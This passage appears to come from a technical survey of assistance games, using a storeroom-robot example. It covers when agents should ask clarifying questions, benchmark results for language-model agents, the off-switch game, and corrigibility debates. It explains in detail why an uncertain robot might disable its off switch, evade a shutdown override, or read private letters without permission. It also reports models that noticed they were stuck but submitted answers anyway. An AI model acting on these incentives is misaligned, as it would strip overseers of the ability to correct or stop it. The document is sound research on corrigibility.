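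Now suppose the describer gives the wrong answer one time in ten, perhaps because they are thinking of another room.

| Answer | Chance of hearing it | Chance that it is right | Best action | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Throw them out" | 63.3% | 94.7% | Discard | 6.84 |
| "Keep them" | 36.7% | 81.8% | Store | 9.27 |

The average is 7.73, so asking is now worth only 0.40. The value falls this quickly because the robot needs to be more than 93.75% sure before it discards anything, and hearing "throw them out" now barely raises its confidence above that threshold. If the describer were wrong more than about 12% of the time, the robot would store the boxes whatever they said, so the call would have no value.

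An answer can also be worth more when the robot is less uncertain. With a truthful describer, asking is worth 2 when the robot thinks the two goals are equally likely. It is worth 3.75 when the robot is 93.75% sure that the describer wants the boxes gone, because discarding and storing are then equally good and a mistake would lose 60. At 99% it is worth 0.6. A robot that asked only when it was less than 90% sure would therefore not ask at 93.75%, where an answer is worth most.

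The robot estimates the value of asking using only answers that fit its candidate goals, so it leaves out answers like "take them to the charity shop". An open question can therefore be worth more than an agent estimates.

### Waiting for the goal

In the earlier example, each minute of waiting lowered the robot's payoff by 0.1. Suppose the describer is on the way back and will say what they want when they arrive. If the robot expects them in *m* minutes, the expected payoff from waiting is 10 − 0.1*m*. If a phone call lowers the payoff by 1, the robot should wait when *m* is below 10 and phone otherwise. If it has no phone, it should wait when *m* is below about 27 and otherwise store the boxes at once.

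*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) studies waiting in an assistance game where the person announces the true reward function in full at a random time. Until then, the agent can see the whole state of the world but can do nothing to learn more about the goal. The paper's examples are a taxi driver without a passenger, who moves close to many likely pickups, and an empty restaurant, which prepares for a range of orders.

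They prove that the agent's expected score has two parts. The first is the reward it collects before the announcement, averaged over the possible goals. The second is the best it could do from the state it is in when the announcement comes, also averaged over the goals and discounted for the delay. In the storeroom, if the boxes are untouched when the robot learns the goal, it can still score 10. If they are at the tip, the best it can do from there averages −10, because it can no longer act on the announcement. If they are stored, it can score at least 7.33, and more if it can still take them to the tip.

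The rule becomes simpler if the announcement has the same probability *p* of coming at every step. The agent should then act as if being in state *s* earned

(1 − *p*) × (average reward at *s*) + *p* × (average of the best total obtainable from *s*),

where both averages run over the possible goals. It must also discount the future more heavily, multiplying its usual discount factor by 1 − *p*. This turns a hidden-goal problem, which can be very hard to solve, into an ordinary planning problem. An agent that expects to hear soon should mostly keep its options open. One that expects never to hear can do no better than pursue the average of the possible goals.

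Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), compared two agents in small grid worlds. Both headed for a target, but one, the cautious agent, also received a penalty whenever an action changed how well it could pursue a set of randomly chosen goals. After ten steps, Turner scored both agents on how well they could do if they then learned a new goal, using 1,000 random goals. In a world where an agent could push a crate irreversibly into a corner, the cautious agent scored higher on 78% of the goals. In a world where an agent could bump into a pacing person, it scored higher on only 49%, and Turner could not explain the difference. In both worlds, the cautious agent did far better when the true goal included avoiding the side effect, and only slightly worse when the true goal was the exact opposite.

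The theory also gives a weight for a penalty of this general kind, *p* / (1 − *p*), the odds that the announcement comes at the next step. That is 1 when *p* is 0.5 and about 0.11 when *p* is 0.1, so an agent that expects a long wait should give less weight at each step to preserving its options. (The thesis draws the opposite conclusion from the same formula, apparently by mistake.)

In this game the agent can't hurry the announcement by asking or delay it, but real agents can do both. Turner and colleagues warn that an agent that values its own ability to pursue many goals may stop people from correcting it, which is the problem behind the off-switch game in the next section. Such an agent may also wander too far for anyone to reach it.

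### Removing part of the instruction

The theory specifies when an agent should ask, and researchers have begun to test whether language-model agents do so. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) at the company Scale AI took tasks that agents could already do and removed information from the instructions. The tasks came from three benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems: MCP-Atlas, in which agents work with a variety of software tools; TheAgentCompany, which simulates office work; and SWE-Bench Pro, in which agents repair real computer programs.

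A language model picked out pieces of each instruction that an agent would need and would find hard to guess, then deleted one or two of them. Each piece was a goal (what to produce), a constraint (a limit or rule), an input (where to find the data) or context. In one office task, the original instruction was to make a payroll spreadsheet showing each employee's total earnings, calculated from an attendance file and a list of salary rates. The altered version included the names of the files and columns but left out the calculation.

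Deleting words doesn't always leave a gap. "Find me all users" is a complete request, even if the original asked for users aged 18 to 34. To check for this, Pu and colleagues ran agents several times on each altered task. They called a gap critical if every attempt failed, divergent if at least one attempt succeeded but the outcomes differed, and benign if every attempt succeeded. When every attempt failed in the same way, another language model judged whether the agents had correctly done what the new wording asked, and the researchers dropped the task if they had. Of the 285 altered tasks that remained, 121 had critical gaps, 94 had divergent gaps and 70 had benign gaps.

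Some agents could question a simulated user, a language model that had the original instruction and revealed only what the altered instruction left out. The table gives results for the 100 variants from MCP-Atlas. An agent succeeded if at least one of its three attempts passed.

| Model | Full instruction | Information missing | Missing, but the agent could ask | Attempts with a question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
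| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |

The scores in the first column are perfect partly because the researchers kept only tasks that Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and a third model had all completed. The drop from those scores and the partial recovery are more informative. Where the gap was critical, Opus 4.5 succeeded on 14% of the variants without asking and on 70% when it could ask.

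The models differed much more on SWE-Bench Pro. GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of attempts, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% and stayed at 79%. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. But asking more was sometimes inefficient. On MCP-Atlas, GPT-5.2 gained less than half as much per question as Sonnet 4.5. When it could ask, its success rate on the variants with benign gaps fell from 95% to 85%, a difference of only two tasks.

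Vague wording caused more trouble than missing wording. In a separate check on the office tasks, Gemini 3 Flash succeeded about 30% of the time when the researchers deleted a detail and 19% when they replaced it with a phrase such as "the file". Pu and colleagues suggest that a deletion can leave an obvious gap, while a vague phrase leads the model to guess confidently. "Clear out" is also a vague phrase.

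They also added a note to Sonnet 4.5's instructions to vary how undesirable it seemed to interrupt the user. The last column shows how much asking raised the average share of a task's requirements that the agent met, from a baseline of 39.3%.

| What the note said about the user | Questions in 300 attempts | Gain from asking (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Sitting with the agent, waiting to answer | 266 | 25.6 |
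| Doing other work, but available | 241 | 23.8 |
| (no note) | 186 | 23.3 |
| Very busy, and not to be disturbed over minor details | 124 | 16.7 |

The agent gained 16.7 points by asking the busy user 124 questions, and only another 8.9 by asking the waiting user more than twice as many. An agent that dropped its least valuable questions first as asking became more of a burden on the user would produce this pattern. But the agent was also instructed not to guess in the first note, and to make reasonable assumptions about small things in the last. It may have followed these instructions without weighing whether each question was worth asking. Pu and colleagues never measured the burden of a question in the same units as success, so their results can't show which number of questions was right.

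All of these agents were told that the task might lack critical information and that they should ask for it. People rarely warn an assistant that their request is incomplete, so agents may well ask less in ordinary use.

### Early answers and late ones

A question can also come too late. Gulati and colleagues at the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers ran four models on 84 of the Scale AI variants, for a total of more than 6,000 runs. To separate the timing of an answer from the agent's skill at asking, they didn't let the agents ask and supplied the missing information themselves, in a message such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The message arrived after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the same model usually needed with a full instruction.

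| Missing information | Never supplied | At 10% | At 30% | At 50% | At 70% | At 90% | Full instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal (MCP-Atlas) | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.80 |
| Input (MCP-Atlas) | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.57 |
| Constraint (SWE-Bench Pro) | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.81 |

The figures are success rates, again with three attempts. On MCP-Atlas, supplying the goal after 10% of the work was almost as good as stating it at the start, but by 70% it no longer helped. The benefit of telling agents where the data was located declined more slowly, perhaps because they can find some of it on their own.

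Gulati and colleagues explain the decline by commitment. Let *C*(*t*) be the share of the agent's actions up to time *t* that depend on the missing information. If the agent can't undo those actions, then

value of the answer at *t* ≤ value at the start × (1 − *C*(*t*)).

In one task the user wanted a CSV file, but the instruction didn't say so, and all three models chose JSON. When a message specifying CSV came at the 10% mark, they switched without losing any work. At 50%, two of the models had to discard three to five actions, and at 90% all three had already finished in the wrong format.

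The bound depends on which actions the agent can reverse, so an agent that must start before it can ask should start with work it can undo, such as storing the boxes.

Gulati and colleagues claim in their abstract that any clarification after the halfway point leaves an agent worse off than none. Their results don't support this. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents that received a missing constraint 90% of the way through succeeded 68% of the time, against 56% for agents that never received it. For a missing goal, the figures were 71% and 46%. The results for missing inputs do fit the claim, at 25% and 33%, but they rest on only 28 combinations of model and task, and the results for goals rest on 18. After correcting for the number of comparisons, the researchers found a statistically significant benefit only for critical gaps in the goal or a constraint, and only up to the 30% mark. It is safer to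 conclude that late answers help less, by an amount that varies with the kind of work.

The team also ran 300 sessions on TheAgentCompany in which the agents could ask questions themselves. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of its sessions, on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, about halfway through, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Gulati and colleagues conclude that models ask about goals far too late. However, they found the early window for supplying goals on MCP-Atlas. On TheAgentCompany, supplying the goal made no reliable difference at any point, because the agents mostly failed even with full instructions.

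These asking rates also differ from the 87%, 79% and 32% that Pu and colleagues measured for the same three models on TheAgentCompany. The two teams used the same warning about missing information but different selections of tasks and different software around the model. How often a model asks seems to depend a good deal on the tasks and software.

### Gaps that appear during the work

The timing results favour early questions, but an agent may not yet know what to ask. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) contains 300 tasks, half software repairs and half database queries, each with three to five gaps. In 42% of the gaps a fact was missing, in 36% the request was ambiguous, and in 22% two requirements contradicted each other. Most gaps show up only as the agent works. For example, a request to count "quick pit stops" looks complete until the agent opens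 the racing database and finds nothing that defines "quick".

Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps in the database tasks when it could explore the databases, and about 11% when it couldn't. An agent that asked all its questions at the start would miss most of what it needed to know. The robot should therefore look inside the boxes before it phones, as long as looking doesn't damage anything.

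Trinh and colleagues score the questions on recall, the share of gaps the agent asks about, and precision, the share of its questions that concern a real gap. They combine the two in a harmonic mean, which is low if either is low. An agent that finds four of five gaps by asking 50 questions has 80% recall and 8% precision, so it scores only 14.5%. The table shows the database tasks, where the success rates again allow three attempts.

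| Model | Success with full information | Success when it had to ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |

The models did even worse on software repairs, with none above 10% in the corresponding results. (Elsewhere, the paper gives the best scores as 38% for databases and 12% for software.) The drop overstates how badly the models ask, because an agent passes a task only if it resolves every gap. An agent with a 61% chance of spotting each of four gaps, independently, would spot all four in only 14% of attempts. The harmonic mean has a different weakness, since it treats all gaps as equally important, even though making a needless phone call does much less harm than throwing out somebody's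 belongings.

Noticing a gap and asking about it were separate skills. The GPT models mostly failed to notice the gap and carried on with a wrong belief. Claude Opus 4.6 often noticed it but did not always ask. In 45% of the failures that the researchers classed as alignment failures, it acknowledged in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

### Newer models and less helpful users

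All three of these studies used simulated users who held the right answer, and the companies have since replaced the models tested. *PersonaCUABench* (October 2026) includes some of the replacements. It tests agents that operate ordinary computer software for simulated users with different characters. On information-finding tasks, where users most often left out requirements, GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23.0% of cases and Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%. No other model asked in more than 5%. These figures are not comparable with the earlier ones because the tasks are different, but they are no evidence that newer models ask whenever something is missing.

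Only 24% of the 609 questions the models asked were about something the user had left out. Another 53% were about something the user had already said, and 23% were about nothing the task required. The answers were also less dependable, and 9% conflicted with the task. Cases with a conflicting answer scored 0.14 on average, and the rest scored 0.29. Harder tasks may explain some of that difference, but in the storeroom an error rate near one in ten was enough to remove most of the value of asking. When *PersonaCUABench* compares attempts at the same task, those with a question did better than those without for four models and worse for five.

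Requiring agents to ask more questions helps up to a point. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) reports that agents writing database queries often stop asking while ambiguities remain, and that their results improve substantially if they must ask a set number of questions first. The gains shrink as the required number grows. With ten questions per query, an average of 4.8 matched a known ambiguity, 2.9 concerned something unimportant, and 1.8 were questions the user couldn't answer.

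A better remedy would be to train agents to judge which questions are worth asking. Woodward, Finn and Hausman's *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019) showed that such behaviour can develop without being taught directly. They trained pairs of simulated agents, a principal and an assistant, to collect one of two kinds of object on a grid. Only the principal knew which kind to collect, but both shared the reward. In one version, the pair lost points whenever the principal moved. The assistant learned to infer the target from the principal's few moves and then collect most of the objects itself. The pair scored 3.6 on average, compared with 1.2 for a principal working alone and 4.0 when the assistant knew the target from the start. In other versions, the assistant learned to seek information and to ask questions through its movements. People who later took the principal's place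 scored higher with the assistant than without it.

Trinh and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter language model by rewarding its questions directly. It gained 0.3 points for each question about a real gap, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and received a further reward at the end for the share of gaps it had found. After training, the model asked better questions and completed more of the tasks held back for testing. Training on database queries also improved its software repairs, and vice versa, which suggests that it had learned something more general than a list of database terms to ask about. The method needs tasks whose gaps somebody has already catalogued, and its fixed penalty can't account for a user whose time is worth more on some days than on others.

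An agent that asks about everything would do well on any test made only of vague requests, so a fair test has to include complete ones. *CLEAT* (2026), which trains agents to ask according to the value of the answer, includes both in its results. Its agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of vague instructions and correctly decided whether to ask in 83.95% of all cases, vague and complete combined.

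Finally, an agent can know what the describer wants and still lack permission to do it. *DelegationBench* (2026) separates the two by having models choose between acting, asking for authorisation, requesting missing information and refusing. The value-of-information calculation does not account for permission and applies to any source of information. If the describer's private letters would settle what to do with the boxes, reading them is worth the same 2.67 to the robot as a truthful answer, and may be quicker than a phone call. A robot that has reason to find out the goal will ask for it only if something else, such as a rule or a large enough penalty, keeps it from getting the answer without permission.

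## Why an uncertain agent accepts correction, and when it stops

When the storeroom robot phones the describer, it still decides what to do with the answer. Deference goes further, because the robot proposes an action and lets the describer decide whether it goes ahead. An agent can have a reason to resist this, because a robot that is off can't achieve any goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell puts it this way: "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". By the literal robot's score, discarding the boxes is worth +10 and being off is worth 0, so that robot gains by disabling any off switch the describer might press.

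Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, show that the deferring robot has a reason to leave the switch alone.

### The off-switch game

In the game, a robot considers one action, whose value to a person is *u*. The person knows *u*, and the robot has only a belief about it. The robot can do one of three things:

- act at once, which is worth *u*;
- switch itself off, which is worth 0;
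- announce the action and wait, so that the person can either allow it (worth *u*) or switch the robot off (worth 0).

A rational person allows the action when *u* is positive and stops it when *u* is negative, so deferring yields max(*u*, 0), the larger of *u* and 0. The robot doesn't know *u*, so it values deferring at the average, E[max(*u*, 0)]. Since max(*u*, 0) is never less than *u* or 0, its average is at least as high as the value of acting, E[*u*], and the value of stopping, 0. If the robot thinks *u* could be either positive or negative, deferring is strictly better than both. This is the rule that free information never hurts, since the robot learns from the person's decision whether *u* is above or below zero.

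Suppose the robot proposes to discard the boxes and, for now, can't store them. After hearing "clear out", it assigns probability 2/3 to *u* = 10 and 1/3 to *u* = −50. Acting is worth −10, stopping is worth 0, and deferring is worth 2/3 × 10 + 1/3 × 0 = 6.67.

The result depends on the person pressing the switch because of what they want. If lightning tripped the switch half the time, regardless of what the person wanted, waiting would be worth half of −10, or −5, and the robot should switch itself off. A random interruption averages the values of acting and stopping, so it can't beat the better of the two. The game also keeps the person's goal fixed, so the robot can't gain by changing what the person wants.

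### When the person makes mistakes

Suppose the describer makes the wrong decision with probability *e*, whichever goal they have. Deferring is then worth

2/3 × 10 × (1 − *e*) − 1/3 × 50 × *e* = 6.67 − 23.33*e*,

which is better than stopping while *e* is below 0.29. At 98% confidence that the describer wants the boxes gone, acting is worth 8.8 and deferring is worth 9.8 − 10.8*e*. Deferring is then best only while *e* is below 0.09. So the robot should defer to a describer who is wrong one time in ten when it is 67% confident, but not when it is 98% confident.

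| Confidence in discarding | Value of acting | Value of deferring if the describer never errs | Deferring is best while *e* is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −20 | 5 | 0.17 |
| 66.7% | −10 | 6.67 | 0.29 |
| 83.3% | 0 | 8.33 | 0.50 |
| 98% | 8.8 | 9.8 | 0.09 |
| 99.9% | 9.94 | 9.99 | 0.005 |

The robot tolerates the most error from the describer when it is 83.3% sure the boxes should be discarded, the point where acting and stopping are equally good. More evidence for discarding makes it more willing to defer up to that point and less willing beyond it. When it is nearly certain, it tolerates almost no error. If the describer errs too often, the robot switches itself off when its confidence is below 83.3% and throws the boxes out without waiting when its confidence is above 83.3%.

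Acting without waiting can be the right choice. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car shouldn't give the child an off switch, because it has little doubt about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving.

People usually make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In the paper's model, the person therefore allows the action with probability 1 / (1 + exp(−*u*/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes (the reverse of β's role in inverse reward design). With β = 10, the describer would allow the disastrous option only 0.7% of the time but would veto the good one 27% of the time. If the robot is 98% confident that the option is good, deferring to this describer is worth 7.2 and acting alone is worth 8.8, so the robot acts alone. The describer would almost certainly have caught a disaster,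 but the robot expects a veto to be a mistake.

If the robot's belief about *u* follows a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, its gain from deferring over the next best option is

Δ = σ² × E[slope] − |μ| × P(override).

The slope is how fast the chance of approval rises with *u*, and an override is a decision against the robot's best guess. The second term is what the robot would lose if overrides had nothing to do with *u*. So the robot defers if it is uncertain enough and the person's approval tracks the value of the action closely enough. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) drops the assumptions of a normal distribution and a particular formula for mistakes, and proves that for any belief and any pattern of error, the robot's choice depends on only five statistics.

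An agent does best when its uncertainty matches its evidence. Designers could try to preserve deference by making a robot more uncertain than its evidence warrants. In calculations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this strengthens the robot's incentive to defer but lowers the value it produces, and the loss is steeper when the robot has more actions to choose from.

### When an order is worth disobeying

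In the off-switch game, the person can only approve or refuse. In *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017), the person orders one of several actions each round, and the robot decides whether to obey. An action's value is a weighted sum of its features. The person knows the weights, and the robot infers them from the orders so far.

Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible robot follows every order if and only if the person giving the orders is rational. If the person sometimes makes mistakes, a robot that combines the evidence from many orders can detect an order that doesn't fit the others and do better by ignoring it. A robot that always obeys can never do better than the person. In the long run, the robot that combines evidence obeys only the orders that are right. It eventually gains more from helping a person who makes more mistakes, but it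 learns more slowly because that person's orders are weaker evidence of what they want.

The proof assumes that the robot's model is correct. Suppose the robot scores plans only by how many boxes leave the building. The describer wants to keep their own boxes and get rid of a former tenant's, so they order the robot to remove half the boxes. If removing boxes is good, removing all of them scores highest, and if it is bad, removing none does. Removing half never scores highest, so the robot treats the order as a mistake, however often the describer repeats it.

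In simulations, Milli and colleagues found that robots whose models lacked relevant features obeyed less than they should, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to, but still did better than a robot that always obeyed. It is therefore safer to give a robot too many features than too few. Hadfield-Menell reports in his thesis that a robot with an incomplete model keeps making errors, however many orders it receives.

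Milli and colleagues also suggest a test for missing features, using a robot that ignores any prior belief and picks the weights under which the orders were most probable. Such a robot nearly always agrees with its first order, because a single order seldom conflicts with every possible set of weights. The robot therefore obeys the first ten orders regardless, and checks for each one whether it would have agreed if that order had been its only evidence. If it often wouldn't have, its model probably lacks a feature, and it obeys from then on. In the simulations, this improved results when features were missing and did not worsen them when none were.

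The test can't catch every fault. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, describes a robot whose model treats two different actions as the same. The storeroom robot would have this fault if it couldn't distinguish loading a box into the storage van from throwing it into a skip. It could watch the describer order box after box into the van, predict every order correctly, and pass the test, then throw every box into the skip when it started work.

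### Mistakes in the agent's own model

Carey's main example is a sign error. Only the human knows the number θ, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability. A risky action is worth 2 − 52θ, so either 2 or −50, and a safe action is worth 1. In 10% of games, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus, and the robot believes that the risky action is worth 2 or 54. Both numbers exceed 1, so nothing the human can tell the robot about θ will make it choose the safe action. The human therefore loses 50 in the 5% of games where the error occurs and θ is 1. These losses lower the average by 2.5, and no game can yield more than 2, so the human's expected payoff is negative whatever they do.

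The same error in the storeroom table would put +50 where −50 should be. When the describer refuses to let the robot discard the boxes, the robot correctly infers that the describer wants them stored, but its faulty table then gives discarding them a value of 50. The refusal therefore makes the robot more inclined to throw the boxes out. In the off-switch game, this robot considers only positive values of *u*, so max(*u*, 0) equals *u* and the robot gains nothing by deferring.

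Carey tries several repairs:

| What the designers add | What the faulty robot does | Best average result for the human |
|---|---|---|
| An off switch the robot can ignore | Ignores it | Negative |
| A hard-coded override that forces shutdown | Shuts down | 0.9 |
| The override, but the robot can avoid the place where it works | Avoids it | Negative |
| The override and a large reward for shutting down | Shuts down, as does the robot without the error | 0 |
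| The override and compensation for shutting down, when avoiding it costs the robot a little | Shuts down | Positive |
| The same, when avoiding it gains the robot a little | Avoids it | Negative |

Compensation means that when the robot is switched off, its score increases by whatever it would have expected to gain from that point if it had stayed on. This is meant to make the robot indifferent to whether it is switched off. But a small advantage on either side then decides what the robot does, and it might gain one by reusing the switch's parts for something else.

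None of this contradicts the theorems of Hadfield-Menell and Milli, which assume that the robot has the right belief given its evidence. Carey objects that people want a shutdown button for the occasions when everything else has gone wrong, so the button shouldn't depend on the rest of the system being right. He would prefer a small module that engineers can verify separately, attached to a system that has no incentive to remove it and a slight incentive to keep it.

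Adam Gleave, who co-wrote *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022), answers that any method can fail if someone implements it wrongly, though he grants that some are more fragile than others. This is a fair reply about the sign error, which testing might catch. It is less persuasive about a missing feature or a wrong theory of how people choose their words, since nobody knows how to list everything people care about.

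### Many rounds and costly questions

Freedman and Gleave change the game but not the robot's model. In the original game, a robot that stays on after a refusal has nothing left to do. Suppose instead that the storeroom robot can store the boxes. When the describer refuses to let it discard them and tells it to switch off, the robot infers that the describer wants the boxes stored. Storing them is worth 10 and switching off is worth 0, so the robot stays on. This may be harmless if the describer only meant "don't throw those out", but it's dangerous if they pressed the switch for a reason that isn't in the robot's table, such as a smell of gas.

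Adding a third reply, "wait", fixes this by letting the person reject the proposal without shutting the robot down. If the person could have said "wait" but chose "off", the robot can infer that none of its actions is worth doing, so it has no reason to stay on.

People also judge long plans less reliably than single actions, so a robot that proposes longer plans has more reason to discount a refusal. The robot could instead ask about one small step at a time. A commenter on *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* doubts that this is safe, because a person may not see where a small step leads, just as nobody could judge a message by approving it one bit at a time. The commenter also argues that human error does little harm if the robot models it correctly. Since the robot's model may be wrong, one of the post's authors suggested keeping several models of the person, as the storeroom robot did with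 the careful and careless describers.

Asking about every step also takes up the person's time, so the robot will skip a question whose answer isn't worth the call. If a call lowers the payoff by 1, a robot that is 99% confident discards the boxes without calling. By the strict definition it has failed to defer, because it never gave the person a chance to stop it. Freedman and Gleave question the definition, because a household robot that asked permission before picking up each mug would be useless. They also note that the robots in their examples mostly fail by pausing or looking for more information, and seldom by carrying out a plan that the person has just refused. They would like to treat acceptance of correction as a matter of degree, but they don't yet have a measure of how much is enough.

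### Fully updated deference

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention an important limit of their result, which is that the robot in the game can learn about *u* only from the person's decision. If it has another source, it might do better to disable the switch, consult that source, and then decide for itself. The storeroom robot could do this, using the describer's private letters as the source.

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has developed this into an objection called the problem of fully updated deference. The blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), which relays his exchange with Russell, explains it with a deliberately silly example. An AI gives equal probability to three theories of what people want: blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples. It starts making blue paperclips, and its programmers try to switch it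 off, which rules out blue. If the AI now bets on one of the other two theories, or makes half of each, it expects to achieve 50% of what is possible. If it thinks that people left to themselves would achieve 60%, it prefers to let them switch it off, as the off-switch argument predicts. But it would do even better to stay on, find out whether people want red paperclips or yellow staples, and achieve 100%.

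This would end well if one of the theories were true, but in the example none of them is. The AI can settle every question it has without discovering that people want neither paperclips nor staples. If it can foresee how its learning will go, it also has a reason to resist shutdown from the start.

An AI can stop deferring while it is still uncertain about its goal. Yudkowsky points out that it will stop investigating once it expects no further evidence worth the effort of gathering. It then acts on a fixed average of the remaining theories, which makes it behave exactly like an agent with one known goal. Designers can't prevent this by making the goal impossible to learn, because deferring is valuable only when people's decisions carry information about the goal, and an agent can collect that information by watching them.

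*CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* reports three replies from Russell. The first is that the AI could become sure of something so wrong only if its designers had given every other goal a probability of zero. With a broad enough prior, evidence would move its beliefs toward the truth. The second is that staying on to observe is itself an action, which might use scarce resources or block a railway line. Unless the AI is sure that people would allow it, the off-switch argument applies, and the AI should propose the action and wait. If observing really is harmless, Russell sees no problem. The third concerns a prior that excludes the true goal but includes a near miss, meaning a goal that would give people 99.9% of what they could have had. That would probably be far better than anything they could achieve without help.

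Yudkowsky answers that every learning rule anyone can now write would end up far from human values, and that maximising the result would destroy everything people care about. A perfect rule would produce an AI that didn't need correction, but that AI still wouldn't let anyone correct it. So if the designers left out one line of code, they could not add it later.

According to the post, the main question is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct. Russell's third reply assumes much of what it needs to show, because it defines a near miss by the size of the loss. A goal can be written almost correctly and still lead to a terrible result, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved for goals that omit a single attribute. Russell's first reply is stronger, but it requires designers to write both a prior broad enough to include the truth and a correct account of how people's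 behaviour reveals it. Yudkowsky's claim that every known rule would be disastrous goes well beyond what the example shows. He seems right in his narrower claim that uncertainty leads an agent to accept correction only for the kinds of error its model allows for.

A describer should let a confident agent act alone only if they are very sure that its confidence is justified. Suppose the storeroom robot is 98% confident and the describer makes the wrong decision 20% of the time. Acting alone is worth 8.8 and deferring 7.64, so if the robot's confidence is justified, the describer loses 1.16 on average by insisting that it defer. But suppose the robot has overcounted its evidence, as it did when it treated a habitual phrase as new information each time, and should be only 67% confident. Acting alone is then worth −10 and deferring 2, a difference of 12. The describer therefore does better by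 insisting, unless they are more than about 91% sure that the robot's confidence is justified. The robot can't settle this for them, because as far as it can tell, the 98% already accounts for its doubts.

### Making correction a separate requirement

If people can't be sure that an agent's uncertainty is well founded, they might want it to accept correction whether or not it is uncertain, a property called corrigibility. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) quotes the definition from Soares and colleagues' *Corrigibility* (2015), which says that a corrigible system "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", even though rational agents have incentives by default to resist. Under this definition, the creators decide what counts as a correction, so they don't have to convince the system that it has made a mistake.

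As Carey summarises their requirements, the system should have an incentive to shut down when somebody presses the button, no incentive to prevent them from pressing it, and no incentive to press it itself. It should also create other agents only if they obey shutdown commands. His faulty robots violate every one of these requirements in at least one game.

Soares and colleagues started with an agent whose utility function is given, and looked for an addition that would make it accept shutdown without otherwise changing its behaviour. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best they achieved was an agent that is indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Such an agent's acceptance of shutdown doesn't depend on doubt about its goal, so in principle it doesn't fade as the agent learns. But indifference gives the agent no reason to keep the switch, and Carey's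 compensated robot shows that very little can upset this indifference. Carey also considers having the robot defer to the human whenever two options are tied. A precisely indifferent robot would then defer at every point where it could shut down, and lose the autonomy that made it useful.

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) replaces the single score with a small set of ranked objectives. A lower objective can't outweigh a higher one, however much is at stake. If deference ranks above finishing the job, a robot that is 99.9% sure about the boxes still asks before it discards them. This guarantees some needless questions, but the robot also asks when its confidence is misplaced. Nayebi's earlier work provides a theoretical reason to keep the set small. It finds that having too many objectives creates complexity barriers to alignment, even for agents with unlimited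 computing power.

Nayebi proves that such an agent is exactly corrigible in a single round of one version of the off-switch game. In that version, private information can lead an ordinary assistant to bypass even a rational person, as Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) show in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*. Another theorem covers many rounds and agents that create other agents. There the system has to learn each objective from data, and the guarantee becomes probabilistic. If the learned objectives and the agent's planning are accurate to within a given error, the chance of violating any safety requirement stays below a bound.

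So the proof no longer requires the agent to have a correct belief about everything the person values, but it does require accurate learned versions of a few objectives, including deference. Nayebi describes meeting this requirement as the main remaining problem, and expects the risk of reward hacking to depend on how well the training data cover the situations the agent will meet and how well people evaluate its behaviour in them. For example, a robot trained to stop when the describer says "stop" might not recognise "hang on a minute" as the same instruction.

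## Goals and descriptions that change during the task

Suppose the describer says "clear out the storeroom" on Monday and "keep the boxes" on Tuesday. For these boxes, the robot would usually be right to drop the first instruction and follow the second. But it may have other rooms to clear under older instructions, and what it should do in those rooms depends on why the describer gave the second one.

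The describer may have wanted the boxes stored all along and worded Monday's message badly. In that case, Tuesday's message is a better description of the same goal, and the robot should treat both messages as evidence about that goal. It should also learn that this describer says "clear out" when they mean "store", and reread its other instructions with that in mind. If it has already thrown out a box, it made a mistake, because the describer wanted the box stored even then.

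Alternatively, the describer's goal may have changed because an auditor announced a visit. In that case, Monday's instruction was accurate when it was given, and any box the robot threw out that day was one the describer wanted gone. The robot therefore has no reason to rethink how this describer uses words, but it should ask whether the auditor's visit affects the other rooms.

The robot may also have caused the change itself, for example by telling the describer that the tip charges a fortune. In that case it can't treat "keep the boxes" as independent evidence of what the describer wants, because it could have got a different answer by saying something else. It has to consider what the describer would have said without its remark, and whether the remark was true.

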